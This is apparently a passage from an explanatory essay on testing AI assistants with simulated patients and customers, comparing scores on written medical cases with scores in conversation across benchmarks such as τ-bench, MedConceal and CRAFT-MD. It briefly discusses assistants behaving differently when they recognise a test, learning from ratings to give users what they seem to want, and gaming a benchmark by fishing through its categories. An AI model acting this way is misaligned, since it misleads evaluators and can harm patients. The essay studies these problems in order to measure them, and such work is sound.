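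More worryingly, the correlation between individual doctors' total scores in the examination and in practice in the 1991 study was −0.04, so doctors who did well in one were no more likely to do well in the other. Four cases are too few to measure a doctor reliably, as the calculation in the previous section showed, and 34 doctors are a small sample. Even so, the margin of error runs only from about −0.4 to 0.3. Using the same cases both times should also have raised the correlation, because a doctor who happened to be good at headaches would have benefited twice.

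Rethans and colleagues argue that an examination predicts practice if the score accounts for efficiency and time. They divided the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory by the length of the consultations, and this score had a correlation of 0.45 between the examination and practice. I'm not sure this is enough to show that the examination predicts practice.

Taken separately, the share of obligatory actions had a correlation of only 0.08 between the two settings, while consultation length had a correlation of 0.49. The agreement between settings seems to have come mostly from how long each doctor took.

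### Facts that only a probing doctor learns

Some actors are given information that changes what the doctor should do, but they reveal it only if the doctor follows up on a hint. Saul Weiner, an American internist, studied facts about a patient's life, which he calls context. Medical Xpress (2010) reported his example of a patient whose asthma is out of control. The textbook response is a higher dose, but that won't help someone who has no insurance and can't afford the medicine. Weiner calls it a contextual error when a doctor misses something like this and chooses the wrong plan.

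*Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) used four scenarios and varied the complications in them. The study involved nearly 400 unannounced visits to more than 100 internists (Weiner, 2013). The doctors' plans were free of error in 73% of visits with uncomplicated cases, 22% of visits where the right plan depended on the patient's circumstances, and 9% where there was also a medical complication. The doctors also followed up fewer of the hints about circumstances than of the medical ones.

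The study had no written version, so it can't show how the same doctors would have done if given all the facts. *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making* reports an earlier experiment with 54 clinicians that gives some idea. Every purely medical error came from failing to obtain a critical fact, but 56% of the contextual errors came from failing to use a fact the clinician had already learned. A written case that mentioned the patient's money troubles could still catch a doctor's failure to take them into account.

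### Why the results differ, and what could carry over to software

The simplest explanation for the gap is that doctors try harder when they know they are being tested. The Bihar practitioners spent an average of 1.6 minutes with the actor playing the father of a child with diarrhoea, and they asked him fewer questions than they had asked the interviewer. Overwork doesn't seem to explain the gap in China, where Sylvia and colleagues found about one patient or fewer waiting when the actor arrived. A difference in effort would also explain why the gap was so small in America, if the doctors there had often spotted the actors. It fits the study of urinary infections less well, because the actors passed for real patients and the overall scores still agreed.

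An assistant doesn't get tired or bored, but its operator may give it less computing time in everyday use than in a test, which has much the same effect. A tester can deal with this by using the same settings as in everyday use. An assistant might also behave differently because it recognises a test, for example from a tidy case history followed by four lettered options. To deal with this, the tester needs something like an unannounced actor, a simulated user whose messages look like those of real people, such as a misspelt message about a sore head.

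Money is another possible explanation, because many rural clinics earn income from the drugs they prescribe. Experiments in India suggest that it matters less than what providers think patients want. Wagner (2024), in *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?*, reports that prescribing of rehydration salts rose by 27 percentage points when patients said they preferred them. Removing the financial incentive made no difference on average, although it did in pharmacies. Wagner estimates that 42% of failures to prescribe the salts occur because providers wrongly believe patients don't want them, 5% because of financial incentives, and 6% because the salts are out of stock.

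*Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for antibiotics in over 2,000 visits by actors. Of the providers who knew that antibiotics were wrong for the child, 62% prescribed them anyway. The experiments again suggested that providers do this because they think patients want antibiotics. That belief again seems to be mistaken, because patients choosing between hypothetical providers didn't prefer the ones who gave antibiotics.

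A language model earns nothing from selling antibiotics, so the financial explanation doesn't apply to it directly, but the explanation about patients' wishes could. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach an assistant to give users what they seem to want. A written case seldom mentions what the patient wants, whereas a simulated user can ask for antibiotics and ask again after the assistant has said no.

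Another difference is that the American results are about groups of doctors and the Dutch results are about individuals. Suppose three doctors score 60, 70 and 80 with actors, and 80, 70 and 60 on vignettes. The average is 70 both times, but the doctors' ranking is reversed. The 2000 study recommended vignettes for measuring care "provided by a group of physicians", and its averages support that use. Four years later, UCSF reported Peabody's view that vignettes were also a very precise measure of an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses. Peabody and colleagues found that vignettes seemed to capture the range of quality among doctors at a site, but the range could be similar even if different doctors were at the top.

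Anyone choosing between two assistants has the same problem, but can run each assistant through thousands of cases under both methods, and the assistant can start each case with no memory of the last. Rethans and colleagues could ask each doctor to see only four patients, twice each.

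## How does a language model play a user who omits or misstates things?

Testing an assistant in thousands of conversations requires a simulated user that costs little to run and stays consistent with its case description. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they built telephone systems for booking trains and restaurants. In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini simulated callers by picking each reply at random, with probabilities that depended only on what the system had just said. The simulated caller had no fixed goal, so it could ask for a cheap restaurant and, two turns later, an expensive one.

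Ten years later, Jost Schatzmann and colleagues at Cambridge solved this with the agenda-based user, a program that plays a caller using a goal and an agenda. The goal lists what the caller wants (say, a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre) and what they need to find out (its phone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, and the program takes each message from the top. If the system asks about price, the program puts "cheap" on top of the stack, and if the system mishears "Italian" as "Indian", it puts a correction there. The caller says goodbye when nothing else is left to say.

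The program eventually sends everything on the stack, so the system can always get the facts it needs. But its messages are codes, such as "inform: food = Italian", and it can't answer a question that its designers didn't foresee. A language model can answer almost anything in ordinary prose, but it may omit a fact or mention one too early. Most of the designs below add lists and records around the model to regain some control over which facts it mentions and when.

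### The loop

A modern test with a simulated user runs roughly like this:

1. Load the case file, which holds the facts, the correct outcome and the scoring standard.
2. Write the user's prompt from the facts the user knows, a persona (age, mood, way of talking) and the disclosure rule.
3. Write the assistant's prompt without any of that hidden material.
4. Start an empty record of the facts revealed so far.
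5. Generate the user's next message.
6. Compare the message with the case file. If it breaks a rule, discard it and go back to step 5.
7. Send the message to the assistant and update the record.
8. Let the assistant reply, or first use a tool such as a database search.
9. Classify the reply and update what the user may reveal next.
10. If either side has ended the conversation, or it has reached the length limit, go to step 11. Otherwise go back to step 5.
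11. Give the judge the conversation, the final outcome and the scoring standard.

Simple tests skip steps 6 and 9 and rely on the model to follow its prompt. The persona and the case can vary separately. *Persona Policies*, the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), adds a paragraph to the simulated user's prompt that makes the user terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague, without changing the task, the private facts or the definition of success. A test can then give an assistant the same task with ten different users. The task's difficulty may still vary, because a persona that shares information selectively may hold back a fact the assistant needs.

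### A shop customer with hidden instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind outside medicine, uses a language model to play customers of a shop and an airline. In one shop task, the customer is Mei Davis. Her hidden instruction is to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

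The assistant sees none of this. It has tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and a written policy that lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. It has to find out who Davis is, look up her order, tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then process the return of the bottle.

When Davis has nothing more to ask, the model playing her sends a stop marker. A program then checks that the database matches the one the correct actions would produce, and that the assistant's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 1 or 0, and the score is their product. This scoring is fast and needs no judge's opinion, but it misses some policy violations. For example, an assistant that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

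A database check is fair only if every faithful performance of Davis leads to the same result. Her instruction tells her to mention both requests together, probably because an assistant that heard only about the exchange might complete it and make the return impossible. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, watched a trial run, removed ambiguities and tried again. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those that the assistant rarely or never solved. Even so, four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they read came from a typo or an ambiguity in the user's instruction.

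They also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If it succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An assistant that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 0.21. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, and its pass^8 was below 25%. The model playing the customer sampled its words with some randomness and the assistant did not, so much of the variation probably began with the customer. The choice of model for the customer matters too: Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed only that model and saw GPT-4o's success rate move by up to nine points.

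### Facts that come out only on request

The simplest way to make a simulated user less forthcoming is to instruct the model, in its prompt, to answer only what the assistant asks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, does this with a persona called "Hard", a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and shares information only when asked.

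The same benchmark has a firmer method for its telephone-support tasks, where the simulated user has a simulated phone. The program introduces a fault, for example by switching on airplane mode. The user complains that mobile data isn't working but can't reveal the cause until it checks the phone, usually at the assistant's suggestion. To keep the task solvable, the program builds it from faults with known fixes, then verifies that all the fixes together solve it and that an incomplete set doesn't.

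A patient's symptoms have to be in the prompt, so medical tests need another way to control the simulated patient's replies. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits each patient's record into single facts, for example that the patient has a headache, that it has lasted two weeks and that bright light triggers it. The AI patient answers from this list. If a reply conflicts with the list, the system suppresses it and adds a warning to the prompt, for example that the record describes a non-smoker. The warning stays in the prompt for later turns.

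When the record doesn't cover a question, the simulated patient may give any plausible answer that doesn't contradict the record, so Gong and colleagues go too far in calling this simulation "hallucination-free". One assistant might ask about family history and get an invented yes while another gets an invented no, and the two would be working on different cases. Saving the first invented answer to the case file would at least give every later assistant the same one.

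It is fair for a simulated user to withhold a fact until asked only if a competent assistant would ask for it. For each case, Gong and colleagues had models draft a list of "must-ask" items from clinical guidelines, and clinical experts then reviewed and filtered the list. For the headache case from the first section, such a list would surely include how the pain began.

### Patients who hold back

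People also keep things from doctors out of shame, fear or mistrust. Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) try to reproduce this with simulated emotions in *MedPI*. Each case starts from a "patient packet", an artificial health record of diagnoses, medicines, test results and dates. The system turns the packet into memories and tags each one with its content, importance, time and emotional tone. After every message from the assistant, a separate model rates 27 of the patient's emotions, from anger to nostalgia. The ratings influence which memories come up next, and so what the patient says. The conversation ends when either side closes it or after 50 messages, and judge models then score it on whichever of 105 scales apply. The study covers 366 patients, nine assistants and 7,097 conversations, with a median length of 13 messages.

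MedPI has no explicit rule for when a patient withholds something. Fajardo and colleagues report that when patients disclosed things depended on how trustworthy the assistant seemed, and that their recall was inconsistent. They describe this behaviour as emergent, give no measurements of it, and argue that it makes the test more valid. It may make the conversations more lifelike, but without a rule, nobody can tell whether a fact stayed hidden because the assistant was clumsy or because the model playing the patient happened not to mention it. In the sample conversation they publish, the patient, Eleanor Rutherford, doesn't hold back much. She has a seizure disorder, and she answers the first open question by listing brain-stimulation devices, diets and surgery as options she wants to discuss.

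Han, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConceal*, wrote the rule as equations. They built 300 cases from a Reddit forum where clinicians answer health questions. The assistant sees a short chart, but the patient has hidden concerns, such as a fear, a false belief or a money problem. One patient with an injured knee lives on a remote island and can't easily reach a specialist. The program marks each concern as hidden, revealed or addressed.

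A concern comes out when the program has collected enough evidence that the assistant is asking well. An evaluating model rates each of the assistant's messages on ten qualities, including emotional responsiveness and whether it gives the patient room to speak. From these ratings, and from how many words the message shares with the concern, a formula estimates the probability p that the message would draw the concern out. The evidence E then changes as follows:

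new E = α × old E + (1 − α) × p

The constant α sets how much earlier messages count. The patient reveals the concern if E passes a high threshold once or stays above a lower one for several turns in a row.

Suppose, using invented values, that α is 0.5, the high threshold is 0.6, and the lower threshold, which E must stay above for two turns, is 0.4. A curt first question with p = 0.2 raises E from 0 to 0.1. A warm, open question with p = 0.9 then raises it to 0.5, which is above only the lower threshold, so the patient doesn't speak yet. If the next message is decent, with p = 0.5, E stays at 0.5 for a second turn and the patient speaks.

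An assistant could try to cheat by going through the benchmark's categories in turn, asking about fears, then money, then false beliefs. The program withholds new evidence on any turn it classifies as this kind of fishing. This makes cheating harder, but a strict classifier would also penalize legitimate questions, since asking a patient whether cost is a problem is good practice in a real clinic.

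Given up to 20 turns, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, drew out 94% of the hidden concerns. It had the lowest empathy rating of the five AI systems, while GPT-5.2, which was rated much higher, drew out only 25%. This casts doubt on the rule, which may reward persistence more than tact. The rule also affects the benchmark's measure of how many turns an assistant takes to address a revealed concern. A concern can't count as addressed until a minimum number of turns has passed, and every AI system averaged 3.0 to 3.1 turns, so the figure probably reflects the minimum and not the assistants.

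### Trust that the assistant can lose

In MedConceal, once the simulated user has revealed a concern, it stays revealed. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that offer emotional companionship against a simulated user who can open up and then become guarded again. One persona is a woman whose parents keep pressing her to meet prospective husbands. Her file lists what she might say, when she may say it, and how she deflects if the subject comes up too soon.

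| What she might reveal | When she may say it | If the subject comes up earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents' pressure is wearing her down | In her first message | Nothing to hide |
| She does want a partner | Once the assistant has understood her feelings without judging them | She laughs it off |
| Her last partner left her and she isn't over it | Once that understanding has lasted at least two exchanges | She plays it down |
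| She is afraid that nobody will ever want her | Once the assistant has also handled an earlier confidence well | She talks in abstractions |

Her trust has five levels, from 0 to 4. While training conversations were being generated, a director model gave each of the assistant's replies one of eight labels, and a fixed table converted the label into a new trust level. A reply that shows accurate understanding raises her trust to level 2, and from there it can rise only one level at a time. A lecture, or a remark about a sore point such as her age, lowers it by one level and makes her guarded about whatever she was about to say. A bland reply drops it to 1 from any higher level.

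At level 4, a lecture moves her down one level and an empty "I see" moves her down three. Liu and colleagues wanted bland replies to lower her level because otherwise a long series of them would leave her fully open, but people probably don't forgive a lecture more easily than a dull answer. They call the gate a specification, not a description of how people confide in each other. In real conversations, it did not predict how much users eventually disclosed.

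During the test there is no director, so the model playing the user has to apply the rule alone. Liu and colleagues trained it to do this on about 33,000 conversations in Chinese and 22,000 in English. To test the training, they ran each persona with a considerate assistant and with one that repeatedly touched on sore points. A persona scored 1 if it revealed deeper feelings only to the considerate assistant, 0 if the choice of assistant made no difference, and −1 if it did the reverse. In English, an untrained model averaged 0.14 and the trained one 0.68. With the inconsiderate assistant, the untrained model still revealed the deepest material in about a third of conversations, compared with 3% to 8% for simulators that followed the rule well.

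Simulators learned nearly all of this skill from artificial conversations. Those trained only on artificial conversations scored 0.61 in Chinese, compared with 0.08 for those trained only on real ones. Raters had judged the assistant's behaviour good in only about 2% of the real conversations, so there were few examples of what users do when the assistant behaves well.

The woman's file also allows her never to mention her deepest fear, however well the assistant behaves. That is acceptable in a companionship test that compares how she responds to different treatment. A medical test can't let the patient withhold a fact that decides the correct answer regardless of what the assistant does, because even a perfect assistant would then sometimes fail.

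### Users who wander, lose patience or get things wrong

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested assistants on booking and customer-service tasks with four kinds of difficult user. The first asks for things the assistant has no tool for, such as a window seat on a train when the booking system can't reserve specific seats. The second drifts off topic and complains if the assistant ignores the digression. The third gets angry when the assistant reports a failure or takes too long, and the fourth sends messages that are extremely short or break off halfway.

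The program keeps these tasks solvable by making sure the assistant receives every fact it needs. It splits the user's goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the assistant has received. If the user tries to leave early, the program makes them give the rest first. When a message breaks off, the program marks the lost part as unsent, so the user says it again. If a needed fact never reached the assistant, the whole conversation runs again. These steps separate failures caused by a difficult user from failures caused by missing information. But an assistant that never asks a question will usually get the facts anyway, so the test can't measure how well an assistant draws out information.

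Simulated users who went off topic reduced success the most, by an average of 29% relative to a cooperative user across five models from 2024 and 2025. Part of the drop comes from a limit of 30 steps per task, which assistants could use up on small talk and complaints. Shim and colleagues also tried describing the difficult behaviour in a prompt, without the rest of their simulator. When this prompted user both went off topic and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini's success on the booking tasks fell from 93.5% to 87.6%. With the full simulator, it fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. Human raters preferred the full simulator's behaviour about 70% of the time, so the prompt alone had probably produced a user who was too easy to deal with.

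None of these users says anything false about the task. To make a user misremember, a tester can store two values for one fact, the true value and what the user believes. The woman with the headache takes an anticoagulant but believes it is a blood-pressure tablet. Her prompt should contain only the belief, because a model given the true value may reveal it. The prompt should also contain a clue to the truth, in her case the card about bleeding. A checker like the one in MedDialogRubrics has to compare her replies with the belief, or it will correct the deliberate mistake.

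For a simulated user to contradict herself, the case description needs two statements and an instruction about when to make each. She might say that she takes no medicines, then mention the tablet when the assistant asks about the card. This is fair if the assistant can resolve the contradiction, perhaps by asking her to read out the label, or if the right advice is the same either way, as it is here because she needs an ambulance whatever the tablet is.

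### Common faults and how developers look for them

A simulated patient may reveal a diagnosis that is in its prompt. The surest way to prevent this is to give the diagnosis only to the judge. The assistant's prompt can also reveal it. In MedPI, all 24 patients who want a diagnosis have anxiety or depression as their reason for the visit, and the assistant receives that reason before the conversation starts.

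Simulated patients may also volunteer everything at once or talk like a textbook. Before using their simulator, Han and colleagues had clinicians help review pilot conversations for both faults. Each reply had to be short, raise only one or two issues, and use wording that suited the patient's background, with no jargon the assistant hadn't introduced. To catch invented facts, developers can automatically compare the patient's statements with the case file, as Gong and colleagues do, but this finds only inventions that conflict with the file.

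The most thorough check is to have people read the conversations alongside the hidden instructions. *AURA* (2025), a study of planning assistants, reports that the simulated customer departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 τ-bench airline conversations. Its errors included volunteering information, leaving out details, and contradicting or misreading the instructions. Barres and colleagues had two people read each conversation and also counted unnatural replies and breaches of the general guidelines. They found errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of those with the simulated phone. The two airline figures differ partly because the readers applied different standards, and the customers also ran on different models.

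Most of these errors were harmless. Barres and colleagues classed an error as critical if it made the task impossible, and found critical errors in 13% of airline, 12% of shop and 6% of telephone conversations. At that rate, a perfect assistant would score about 87% on the airline tasks. A better model playing the user should make fewer mistakes, but a developer still has to check successful conversations as well as failed ones, because some simulated customers make a task easy by volunteering the answer.

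## How far do scores fall when a written medical case becomes a conversation?

In most medical comparisons, a language model's accuracy is 10 to 40 percentage points lower when it has to interview an AI patient than when it reads the whole case at once. The size of the drop depends on the model and on the design of the test, such as whether the model can pick its diagnosis from a list.

### The CRAFT-MD experiment

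Several later tests resemble CRAFT-MD, which Johri and colleagues published in 2025. They took 1,800 of their 2,000 cases from practice questions for the American medical licensing examination, covering 12 specialties, and 100 from an online question bank on skin disease. Dermatologists wrote the last 100 privately, to guard against models having seen them in training. The four models tested, all now several generations old, were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

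In the conversation, the assistant could ask only one short question at a time. The AI patient answered in a single sentence and was supposed to reveal only what it was asked about. The conversation ended when the assistant announced a final diagnosis, or as soon as it sent a message without a question mark. Johri and colleagues ran every case five times.

Each of the four forms described in the first section (written case, full conversation, opening description alone, and conversation rewritten as a paragraph) came in two versions. In one, the model chose from four diagnoses, which it saw only after the case or conversation. In the other, it had to name the disease itself. An answer in this second version scored zero if it named two diseases or was more specific than the official one, such as "Hodgkin's lymphoma" for "lymphoma", but a less specific answer counted as correct.

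| What the model had to go on | GPT-4, four options | GPT-4, no options | GPT-3.5, four options | GPT-3.5, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written case | 82.0% | 48.6% | 65.7% | 37.5% |
| Full conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% | 43.5% | 12.3% |
| Conversation rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% | 50.7% | 17.4% |

With options, GPT-4 lost 19.3 points in conversation, or 24% of its correct answers. Without options it lost 22.2 points, or 46%.

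Part of the difference between 24% and 46% comes from guessing. Anyone who picks at random from four options gets about 25% right, which props up a weak score. The usual correction removes those 25 points and rescales the rest:

corrected score = (score − 25) / 75

This correction changes 82.0% to 76% and 62.7% to 50%, so the corrected score falls by about a third. The correction is rough because models sometimes refused to choose an answer when the conversation contained too little information, and Johri and colleagues marked those refusals as wrong.

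Removing the multiple-choice options from the written cases lowered GPT-4's score by 33.4 points, while switching to conversation and keeping the options lowered it by 19.3. Comparing a multiple-choice exam with an open-ended conversation would show a fall of 55.6 points, from 82.0% to 26.4%, but well over half of that fall would come from the missing options.

Some exam questions have several reasonable answers once the answer options are removed, as the dermatologists found when they checked the public skin cases. Yet dermatologists who answered the written skin cases scored about the same without options (87%) as with them (86%).

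The third row of the table helps show how much the assistant gained by asking questions. With options, GPT-4 scored 30 points lower when it saw only the patient's opening description than it did on the written case. Asking questions recovered 10.7 of those points, a little over a third. Without options, it recovered 13.1 of 35.3 points, about the same share.

Rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised GPT-4's score by another 4.2 points when it was given answer options. Without options, the score rose by 0.8 points, which could be chance. Rewriting should have helped much more if the main problem had been that the facts were scattered over many messages. Most of the loss is more likely due to facts missing from the conversation, although GPT-3.5 wrote the paragraphs and may have made some details less precise.

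Some of those facts were missing because of the instructions. The prompt listed topics the assistant should ask about but left out physical examination and laboratory tests, and some of the written cases included results from these. An assistant that followed the prompt exactly could therefore miss evidence it would have had in the written version.

### Adding test results

In August 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* extended the comparison to newer models and dealt with this problem by adding a second program that held the examination findings, laboratory results and scans. The assistant could query both this program and the AI patient. The 815 cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

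With answer options, OpenAI's o1 fell from 79.8% on the written cases to 69.1% in conversation, GPT-4o from 74.5% to 51.3%, and LLaMA-3-70B from 70.9% to 49.7%. A LLaMA model retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 fell the most, from 69.0% to 34.0%. Like o1, it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain why o1 lost only 13% of its correct answers. The options also helped o1. Without them, it scored 31.7% in conversation, and GPT-4o scored 20.7%.

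*AutoMedic* (Park and Kim, 2025) automates the whole procedure. The program takes a set of exam questions, discards those that don't describe a patient, and turns the rest into cases. It divides each case between an AI patient, which is given the history, and an AI staff member, which is given the test results. The assistant starts with little more than the patient's age and sex, can take up to 20 turns, and then answers the original multiple-choice question. In the baseline, the assistant gets the complete question at the start.

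Every model did worse in conversation. The gap was minimal for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and large for the same DeepSeek-based model that had done badly on the JAMA cases. Oh and colleagues found that this model sometimes ended the conversation inappropriately. The score of Med42, a model tuned on medical text, also fell a lot, and the model sometimes answered its own questions without waiting for the patient. Such failures to follow the simulation's rules have little to do with medicine, but they lower a model's score however well it could have questioned a patient.

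Oh and colleagues combine a model's written and conversational accuracy into one score by multiplying its conversational accuracy by the ratio of conversational to written accuracy. An assistant that scores 80% on the written cases and 60% in conversation gets 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45, while one that scores 60% on both gets 0.6. Both would diagnose the same number of patients correctly in conversation, but the first gets a lower score because it did better on the written cases. The gap helps identify a model's weaknesses, but it is a poor measure of the model's quality.

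### Open answers on both sides

The fairest comparisons give no answer options in either test. One is MedRoundsQA, Mohamed and colleagues' test from the first section, which has 1,387 cases and allows at most 20 turns of conversation. All fifteen models tested scored lower in conversation than with the complete records, by 13 to 39 points. The best model, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 72.0% to 41.9%. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, fell the least, but it scored only 33.2% with the complete records, so its score had much less room to fall.

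The assistant also got a short chart note with examination findings before the conversation, so failing to request an examination can't explain much of this fall. The marking may explain some of it. An answer such as "appendicitis or gastroenteritis" counted as wrong. Mohamed and colleagues read 943 failed conversations and found hedging or vague proposals for further tests in 40% of them. They judged that the models in these conversations already had enough evidence to commit to a diagnosis. Still, a doctor who hesitated between two diseases but ordered the right scan would be closer to helping the patient than this marking suggests.

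*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most closely matched comparison between written cases and conversations. It uses 1,000 simulated consultations based on real patients described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the conversation, the assistant starts with a one-sentence referral and can question the patient or request tests, up to 50 times in all, before it gives a diagnosis. The written version contains the patient's entire script and every test result, including images, which is exactly the information the assistant could have obtained by asking. A diagnosis counts as correct if it names the right kind of disease, even if it misses the exact subtype.

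| Cases | Model | Written case | Conversation | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD, with options | GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 19.3 | 24% |
| CRAFT-MD, no options | GPT-4 | 48.6% | 26.4% | 22.2 | 46% |
| JAMA, with options | GPT-4o | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23.2 | 31% |
| JAMA, with options | o1 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 10.7 | 13% |
| MedRoundsQA, no options | GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 35.9 | 53% |
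| MedRoundsQA, no options | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 38.8 | 61% |
| MedRoundsQA, no options | Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 30.1 | 42% |
| NEJM, no options | Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 61% |
| NEJM, no options | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 48% |
| NEJM, no options | GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 44% |
| NEJM, no options | GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | 32% |

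Ravenda and colleagues tested seven models, and each lost between 24.8 and 36.5 points when the written cases became conversations. They also gave GLM 5.3 Flash's conversations, without its diagnoses, to the other six models, and all six scored higher with these than with their own. GPT-6 Luna rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, and Llama 4 Scout from 23.6% to 48.0%. But every model remained between 9.9 and 27.6 points below its score on the written cases, so even GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer of the seven, had missed important evidence.

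Two features of this test probably make the gap larger than it would be in an ordinary clinic. First, the written version includes the results of every test the real doctors ordered, and some of those results nearly establish the diagnosis. Second, the cases are published, some of them decades ago, so they may be in a model's training data. A model trained on a case would recognise it more easily from the full description than from a one-sentence referral, which would raise its written score more than its conversation score.

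### Small gaps and reversed gaps

A few recent results seem to show that the gap has closed or even reversed. The clearest reversal is in *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for which clinicians wrote 333 cases for an AI patient and a simulated clinic. GPT-5.4 made the right diagnosis 80.2% of the time in conversation, 12.9 points more often than from a written summary. GPT-5.4-mini gained 8.7 points and GPT-4o-mini gained 2.4.

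This comparison isn't closely matched. The written version contained what a patient might put on an intake form, such as the main complaint, medical history, medicines and allergies. In the conversation, the assistant could also order tests and read the results. GPT-5.4 may therefore have scored higher in the conversation only because scans and blood tests help with diagnosis.

In the same comparison, DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, despite the extra information. It asked about 88% of the topics that the clinicians considered essential, almost as many as Claude Opus 5 (90%), so missed questions can't be the main reason for the drop. But it completed all the required tests and other actions in only 14% of cases, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 5. It may have had trouble operating the simulated clinic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a related model, had the smallest drop of the seven models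 in Ravenda and colleagues' evaluation, where requesting a test took a single simple command.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on patients with one to four conditions at once and counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the right set. For adults and children with a single condition in one collection of cases, GPT-5.6 scored 30% from the full record and 27% after an interview, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 76% to 22% on the same cases.

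GPT-5.6's score dropped only a little, mainly because it was so low with the full record. The two models finished only five points apart in conversation, so the small drop doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is a much better interviewer. On a second collection of cases, built from a guide to diagnosing children, GPT-5.6's score fell from 39% to 18%.

### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

Better models get more diagnoses right in conversation, but they don't reliably lose fewer percentage points when a written case becomes a conversation. In Ravenda and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Luna scored 47% in conversation and the much weaker Ministral 8B scored 22%, yet their scores had fallen by about the same amount, 36.5 and 34.2 points. Luna's loss was clearly smaller as a share of its written-case score (44% against 61%). The loss in points is the more useful figure for judging whether models still miss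 many diagnoses when they have to interview the patient, while the conversation score is more useful for choosing an assistant.

Within the same test, newer models sometimes lose less than older ones and sometimes more. Johri and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral-7B. With answer options, the newer version scored 19.6 points higher than the older one on the written cases but only 9.5 points higher in conversation, so the gap between written and conversational scores grew from 11.0 to 21.1 points. In MedRoundsQA, Kimi-K2.5 (2026) lost somewhat less than GPT-4o (2024), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) lost more.

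Comparing models across tests is even less informative. GPT-4o's score fell 23.2 points on the JAMA cases with answer options and 35.9 points on MedRoundsQA without them. These drops differ by nearly 13 points for the same model, which is more than most of the differences between model generations.

The conversation scores in KlinikeBench are the best evidence that the gap between written and conversational performance is closing. On the same 333 cases, GPT-4o diagnosed 66.4% correctly, GPT-5.4 80.2%, GPT-6 Astra 87.4% and Claude Opus 5 90.7%. Claude Opus 5 could score at most 9.3 points higher with written descriptions, so for the strongest models any gap on these cases must be small.

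These cases may be easier than most, because many started from a chosen disease and its known findings, whereas the NEJM publishes patients who puzzled their doctors. Ravenda and colleagues tested seven models on the NEJM cases, none of which was its developer's strongest. GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 might lose far fewer than 25 points on the NEJM cases, but these comparisons include no matched result for either model on cases that hard.

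They also don't show how many points a good doctor would lose. The dermatologists in CRAFT-MD answered written cases but didn't interview the AI patient. In MedRoundsQA, three resident physicians interviewed an AI patient for 60 difficult cases and got 48% right, compared with an average of 27% for five older models, but the physicians didn't diagnose the same cases from the full records. Some loss is unavoidable for anyone who has to find the facts first. Without doctors' scores on both tests, we can't tell how much of a model's loss a better interviewer could avoid.

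## Why do scores fall?

An assistant can do worse in conversation for four reasons. It may never obtain a fact it needs. It may get the fact in different words that point less clearly to the answer. It may have every fact but fail to combine them because they came in separate messages. Or it may give a wrong answer early and keep building on it after better information arrives. Missing facts seemed to cause most of the drop in scores in CRAFT-MD, since rewriting its conversations as single paragraphs recovered little of it. Several experiments outside medicine eventually give the assistant every fact, which makes the other three causes easier to see.

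### One instruction, delivered in five ways

Laban and Hayashi designed the experiment that most later experiments copy. They divide an instruction into pieces called shards, each holding one item of information. The snowball problem from the first section has five shards, and the last one, about the melting, changes Jay's answer from three hours to five hours.

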